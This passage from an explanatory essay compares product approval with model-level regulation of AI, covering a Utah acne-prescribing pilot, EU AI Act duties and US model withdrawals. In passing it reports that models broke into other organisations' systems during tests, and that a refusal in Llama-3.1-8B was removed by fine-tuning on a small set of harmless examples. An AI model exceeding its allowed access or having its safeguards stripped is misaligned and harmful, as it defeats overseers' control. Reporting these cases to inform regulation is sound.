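1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
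3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has referred to a clinician.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

These targets are sensible, but the samples are small. With 95 agreements in 100 independent cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level used earlier. Two physicians could stop a dangerous prescription in that stage, so a lack of serious harm would be evidence about the AI with their checks in place. The next stage is a better test of the AI itself. If 500 patients went through it without a serious event, the upper bound on the rate of such events would be about 0.6%.

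Sampling can miss rarer mistakes. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong. That month's 10% sample has about a 59% chance of including none of the five. Physicians would still see any that caused a reported side effect, so the errors most likely to be missed are those that cause none, such as prescribing a useless cream or mistaking another skin disease for acne.

The state's main defence of this arrangement is that it produces evidence nobody could get in advance. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), about an earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions, describes such agreements as controlled tests that let the state gather data and report to the legislature. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. The pilot can show what those tests can't, such as whether real patients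 will photograph their faces properly or come back when a treatment fails. He hopes to extend the service to patients from the age of 13, and to influenza and urinary infections, but success with acne would be weak evidence for doing so.

### Model duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which apply even if the provider has no particular product in mind. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video, though there are exceptions. Providers must document the model and explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it.

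Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which could significantly affect the EU market through their reach or their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the group, and the Commission can add a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

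Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a provider from these duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

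The provider runs the evaluations, and no European authority has to approve a model before its release. Counting training operations is a crude way to choose which models to examine, because it measures how much computation went into training, not how dangerous the model is. But a provider can estimate the count before training ends, when there is no finished model to test.

### The American measures of June 2026

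The US government has also begun to act on models themselves. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this is a licensing system in practice.

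Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days before the withdrawal. If these were the two models withdrawn, as the timing suggests, the government removed the restricted product as well as the public one. That would make sense if officials thought the weights were too dangerous behind any filter, or if they didn't trust the filters.

Outsiders can't tell what the government's review establishes. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials were still refusing in early November to release information on the framework. They could disclose what the tests are meant to measure and whether testers leave a product's safeguards on without revealing the test tasks, which developers could train models to pass and attackers could learn from. Without that information, a hospital or school can't treat a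 model's release as evidence that the model is safe for any particular use.

### How the EU joins the two

Under the AI Act, a developer keeps the duties for its model when another company builds it into a system, and that company takes on the duties for the system, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025) explains. The developer must supply documents on the model's intended tasks, technical requirements and acceptable uses. The company that builds the homework tutor can use these documents to assess its own product, without investigating the weights from scratch.

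Article 25 of the Act deals with products that change hands or purpose. A company, public body or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

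Suppose the homework tutor only gives hints, and a school starts using it to mark examinations. Marking is a high-risk use, so the school would become the provider and take on the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The seller would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to give the school information and technical access unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn the tutor into a high-risk system.

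This is close to Houkes and Vermaas's view that someone who devises a new use plan is a designer. It also puts the duty on the party that knows about the new use. But a school is far less able than the seller to test the tutor, and the exception can leave it without help when it needs help most. The best defence of the exception is that a seller shouldn't have to support a use it ruled out. A school in that position should probably buy another product.

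A change to the weights falls under a different rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which aren't binding, set out when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

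The two rules could affect the homework tutor as follows:

| Change | Who has the duties for the model | Who has the duties for the product |
|---|---|---|
| A school uses the tutor to mark examinations, with the same weights | The original developer | The school, as provider of a high-risk system |
| A tutoring company fine-tunes the weights with 1% of the original computation, and the tutor still only gives hints | Normally the original developer alone | The tutoring company |
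| The company retrains the weights with 40% of the original computation | The original developer, and the company for its modification | The tutoring company |

The one-third threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to whether safety has changed. Cao and colleagues, for example, undid one of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals by fine-tuning the model on only 1,600 harmless examples. If the examples averaged 200 tokens, one pass through them covered 320,000 tokens, while Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion. For a given model, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning used about one part in 47 million of the original computation, or about one 16-millionth of the threshold.

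Article 25 of the EU AI Act fills part of this gap. Fine-tuning a high-risk system can count as a substantial modification, however little computation it takes, if the original assessment didn't cover the change and the change affects whether the system complies with the Act. This rule doesn't apply to fine-tuning a chatbot that isn't high-risk.

The Commission also uses "model" more broadly than a tester would. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that a model still counts as the same model when its original provider develops it further. A single model in the legal sense can therefore include several sets of weights that behave differently. The provider must keep its documents up to date, but a buyer still has to ask which version the tests covered.

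### What each approach misses

Product approval starts too late for some dangers. The models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests were not part of any product that a device regulator would have reviewed. People who steal a model's weights or download them legally don't need an approved product to use them. The FDA's device rules also cover only medical products, so an agent that runs a company's servers could use the same weights as a cleared device without FDA review.

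Even for medical products, reviewers may lack information that only the model's developer has. Outside advisers to the FDA warned that a device maker using someone else's model might struggle to provide error rates and estimates of uncertainty. Separate reviews can also miss a weakness that devices share. If ten devices run on one model, each may pass its own review, but one bad update to the model could make all ten fail at once.

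The best argument for product approval is that patients encounter the product, with its instructions, filters and supervision. A reviewer can say what would count as a failure and compare the harm with the benefit for a known group of people. Product approval also lets regulators accept a useful product built on an imperfect model. For example, UpDoc's fixed algorithm may make its dosing safe even if the language model would be very bad at choosing doses.

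Examining the model has the opposite weakness. *Safe before sale*, a 2024 discussion paper on applying the FDA's methods to foundation models, lists things a reviewer should consider, including the context of deployment, the users' competence and whether people can choose not to deal with the system. These facts don't exist until someone has a product in mind. An evaluation for systemic risk could find that a model gives no help with biological weapons without showing how often it confuses milligrams with micrograms. A model well below the 10²⁵ threshold could make that mistake too, and its provider normally wouldn't have to evaluate it for systemic risk.

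The best argument for examining the model itself is that a dangerous ability goes wherever the weights go. The makers of thousands of products can learn of the danger from one examination, which most of them could never carry out themselves. The examination can also happen before release, which matters most for open weights because nobody can recall them. The developer is usually the only party with access to the training data, the earlier versions and the unrestricted model, so it is reasonable to make the developer pay for the work.

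A regulator that approves both models and products still needs a way to pass information between the two processes. If an examiner finds a serious fault in a model, someone has to know which approved products use that model. If hospitals report similar errors in several products, someone has to notice that the products share a model. The FDA's proposed files could help with the first problem if they included reliable notice of updates, but they would be voluntary, and the agency recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose.
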